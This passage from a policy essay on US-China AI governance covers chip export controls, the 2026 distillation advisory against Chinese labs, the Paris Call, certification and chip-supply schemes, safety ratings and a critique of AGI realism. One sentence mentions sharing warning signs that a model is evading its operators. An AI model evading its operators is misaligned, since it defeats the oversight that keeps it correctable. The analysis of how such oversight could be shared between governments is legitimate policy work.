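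Congress is another reason to doubt that a president who promised chips could deliver them. Tang reports that the House has passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, and that one of several Senate proposals would let Congress review licences for sales of advanced chips to China. Controls imposed by Congress can also last a long time. After it put commercial satellites on the munitions list, most of them stayed there for fifteen years.

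China might not want the reward either. After Washington allowed H20 sales to resume in 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. They may have wanted to protect Huawei's market or gain a bargaining advantage, but depending on a rival's chips is also a real risk. Both governments can therefore treat the same sale as a threat, Washington because it strengthens China and Beijing because it gives the United States leverage over China.

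Remote access could solve part of this problem. If an agreement collapses, a data centre in a third country can cut off a customer within minutes, whereas chips already shipped to Shanghai stay there. The seller can also see more of what the customer does. The November 2026 rule was meant to close off such access, but it set up a licensing system through which Washington could grant it. As a reward, remote access would be worth less to China than owning the chips, and Chinese companies would hesitate to train their most valuable models where Americans might observe them.

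### The distillation accusations

In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, used publicity against China's AI industry. Their joint advisory on distillation (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models through millions of requests.

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects its replies, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The agencies accept in the advisory that the technique is legitimate and useful in itself. They object that the six companies broke American firms' terms of use, hid behind intermediaries to get around geographic restrictions, and threatened "U.S. technological leadership". They think the Chinese government probably knew.

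Some of the advisory's dates do not match. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, many months after R1 and V3 first appeared. The agencies may have meant later versions of the Chinese models. Even if this is an error, it does not refute the main accusation, which Anthropic had made against three of the companies in February. But outsiders cannot inspect the intelligence, so they have to judge the agencies partly by such details.

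In talks that July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in November. Reuters also reported that one American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The episode is a poor test of whether reputation can enforce an AI agreement, because no agreement prohibited what the companies did. China could reply that the companies had broken a contract at most, and that developers everywhere use distillation. The accusation was also easy to dismiss because it came from a rival's security agencies, as one would expect from Terman's work on human rights criticism. The advisory recommended that American companies detect suspicious accounts, share intelligence, and subtly alter the answers they gave to suspected distillers, and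 it made no requests of China.

Despite the accusation, the two governments announced their AI dialogue later the same month. Such an accusation would be stronger if it rested on a shared rule. If the parties had agreed, for example, that developers must not remove another company's safeguards when copying its model, an inspector could establish a breach, and China could not defend itself by saying that everyone does it.

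### The Paris Call

France tried a cooperative form of reputational pressure in November 2026. President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 participants, most of them by video, and said AI posed real risks to "our collective security". The resulting Paris Call committed its signatories to develop common methods for testing advanced models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and share warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promised to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training.

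The Dutch government's copy of the Paris Call lists nine national leaders, including those of Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The United States did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussion, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

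CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is weak. It sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and the signatories will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incidents. A company could do very little for years without clearly breaking a commitment, so critics would struggle to shame it.

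The promise to publish comparable test results is the most useful part. When companies publish results in the same format, journalists, insurers and customers can see which company has fallen behind or published nothing. The exception for sensitive findings could weaken this. Governments most want to keep results on biological weapons or cyberattacks secret, for good reasons, but those results also matter most to an agreement.

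### Four tools for an AI agreement

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed tying market access to certification. An international organization would check whether each country properly regulates the AI developers on its territory. Participating countries would then refuse imports that contain AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. The proposal is modeled on civil aviation, where the UN's aviation agency audits national safety authorities and the United States restricts flights by airlines from countries it judges to fall short.

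The EU could impose such a condition, since its AI Act already sets terms for selling AI in a large market, and Japan, Britain and Canada might join. The current American administration probably would not accept an international certifier. Governments that imposed the condition would also need a defence under trade law, and border checks wouldn't stop people from downloading the many Chinese models whose makers publish the underlying files. The penalty would mostly hurt companies that sell AI services or products abroad. It could make skipping a safety test unprofitable, but it wouldn't affect secret military projects, which the proposal excludes.

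Choosing a certifier that both Washington and Beijing trust is another problem. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) suggests that technically capable middle powers such as South Korea, Singapore and India could take this role. Tran argues that advanced models are too complex for anyone to explain fully, so trust has to rest on audits and procedures, as it does with medicines that scientists only partly understand. These middle powers have good relations with both sides, but they also depend on both. Singapore is among the five countries whose chip purchases Washington restricted in November 2026, so as a certifier it would have to worry about its own supplies when it judged an American company.

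The best-known plan for conditional chip supply is Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", one of 43 works reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). Member countries would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and jointly keep chips and other essential inputs from countries that stayed out. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could impose the plan because their companies dominate the production of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Governments have already shown that they will withhold chips, but getting them to supply a rival that complies is harder.

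The plan would work best on third countries. A Gulf state that wants to build data centres would lose a great deal if its supplies stopped, and it is unlikely to win an AI race on its own. China has more to gain from cheating and has its own chip industry to fall back on. It might also see the plan as a club designed to keep it behind. Hatz cites an argument by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan for this reason, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. On that view, Washington and Beijing need to agree on what a stable balance in AI would look like before they can agree on who gets chips.

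Published ratings face fewer political obstacles, because private groups can issue them without government permission. The Future of Life Institute graded seven leading AI companies on safety in July 2025 and gave none more than a C+. Governments still control access to the most sensitive information, and a rater that relies on public documents can reward companies for good paperwork. A rating from a rival government is less credible. When the American AI centre published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Lutnick used it to warn against relying on foreign AI, which made a technical report look like advertising.

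Ratings alone would do a cheating government very little harm compared with a big military gain. They are better suited to pressing companies to publish their tests and admit evaluators, especially if insurers and large customers refuse to deal with the worst performers.

Technical help is the cheapest way to secure compliance from governments that are willing but lack the staff. In *Moving beyond competition*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding examined 714 documents from the UN, the WTO, the OECD and NATO and identified five promising fields for cooperation on AI: farming, education, health, the environment and cybersecurity. Their evidence is a weak guide to China's willingness to take part, since 508 of the documents came from the OECD and NATO, to which China does not belong. Cybersecurity is also an awkward choice, because a tool that finds weaknesses to repair can also help an attacker.

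Help with the safety of the most advanced models would be harder to arrange. Hatz describes a study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety. Simple information was easy to share, but complex safety devices required close technical work, in which each side risked exposing secrets. The AI equivalent of simple information might be a list of warning signs that a model is evading its operators, which rivals could exchange without revealing how they built the model. Such help would be useful for preventing accidental breaches, but withdrawing it would hardly punish anyone, so it would not deter a government that had decided to cheat.

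### How security framing can help

The strongest argument for a security frame is that it gives governments reasons and powers to take steps that an agreement would need. For example, Washington wrote the November 2026 chip rule to hold China back, but the rule also obliges data centres abroad to find out who is using their chips. An agreement that limited the training of dangerous models would depend on that information. The rule would therefore raise the chance of detection in the compliance inequality, but only if the other parties could get the data, which a security agency may not want to share.

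Security language can also protect technical work when political support for "safety" disappears. Both AI institutes survived changes of name, and both kept testing for biological and cyber risks. Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) makes deliberate use of this language. It starts from a formula familiar to American security officials,

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

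and uses it to argue for better testing, early warning and incident reporting. The multiplication means that a government can reduce the total risk by making hospitals and laboratories less vulnerable, even if it cannot change a rival's intentions. This is close to risk framing, although it comes from the vocabulary of national security.

A sense of danger may also make leaders consider proposals they would otherwise dismiss. Hatz cites the plans for international control of atomic energy after 1945, which got a serious hearing but failed. The September 2026 agreement on an incident channel is a modest success. Rivals that fear AI accidents or misreading each other's signals benefit from such a channel, even if they disagree on other issues.

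Most of these measures, like the safeguards that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe, are in a government's interest whatever its rival does, so they offer less support for an agreement in which each side gives up an advantage.

### The critique of AGI realism

AGI realism is the view that a security frame should lead to competition. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out this view in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, will decide military power, so the United States must lead and must avoid a disaster on the way. He also argued that a secure lead would give the leader time to be careful. This last point has some support. Eoghan Stafford and colleagues, whose model Hatz reviews, found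 particular dangers when competitors are closely matched.

The argument depends on the lead lasting, but it may not. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites figures showing that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, from early 2024 to early 2025. These figures measure test performance, and the gap in computing power remains wide. Still, a follower can catch up at lower cost through distillation and smuggling. The United States would then have permanently given up oversight for an advantage that might last only months.

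It is also uncertain how much military power a lead in AI would confer. The United States had an enormous technological advantage over the Taliban but lost the war in Afghanistan, because most wars depend on how much each side is willing to spend and suffer. That war is a poor guide to one between great powers, in which both sides might use everything they have. A system that could disable an opponent's nuclear forces would also matter much more than better drones. The comparison is mainly a reason not to assume that every advance in AI has decisive military value.

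An American bid for dominance may provoke the response it is supposed to prevent, because if Chinese leaders believe that an American lead would be permanent, they have reason to race harder, take more risks with safety or sabotage American data centres. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed that the threat of such sabotage could keep the peace, as the threat of nuclear retaliation did. Each side would have to detect a dangerous project in time and attack it without starting a wider war, and no one has shown that either is possible.

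Critics of AGI realism can accept that AI matters to national security and still ask governments to say which capabilities are dangerous, such as designing pathogens or breaking into power grids, and to stop treating all progress by a rival as a threat. They can also support some export controls, as Washington did in November 2026, when it tightened its chip rules the same week it met Xi. A narrower frame would make compliance easier because each side would give up only a few capabilities, many of which it would fear in anyone's hands.

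The disagreement is over whether the side that finishes second can catch up. If it can do so within a year, the gain from cheating is modest, and inspections backed by moderate penalties might be enough to deter it. If the side that finishes first could keep everyone else from catching up, no loss of markets, chips or reputation would deter a government that expected to win.
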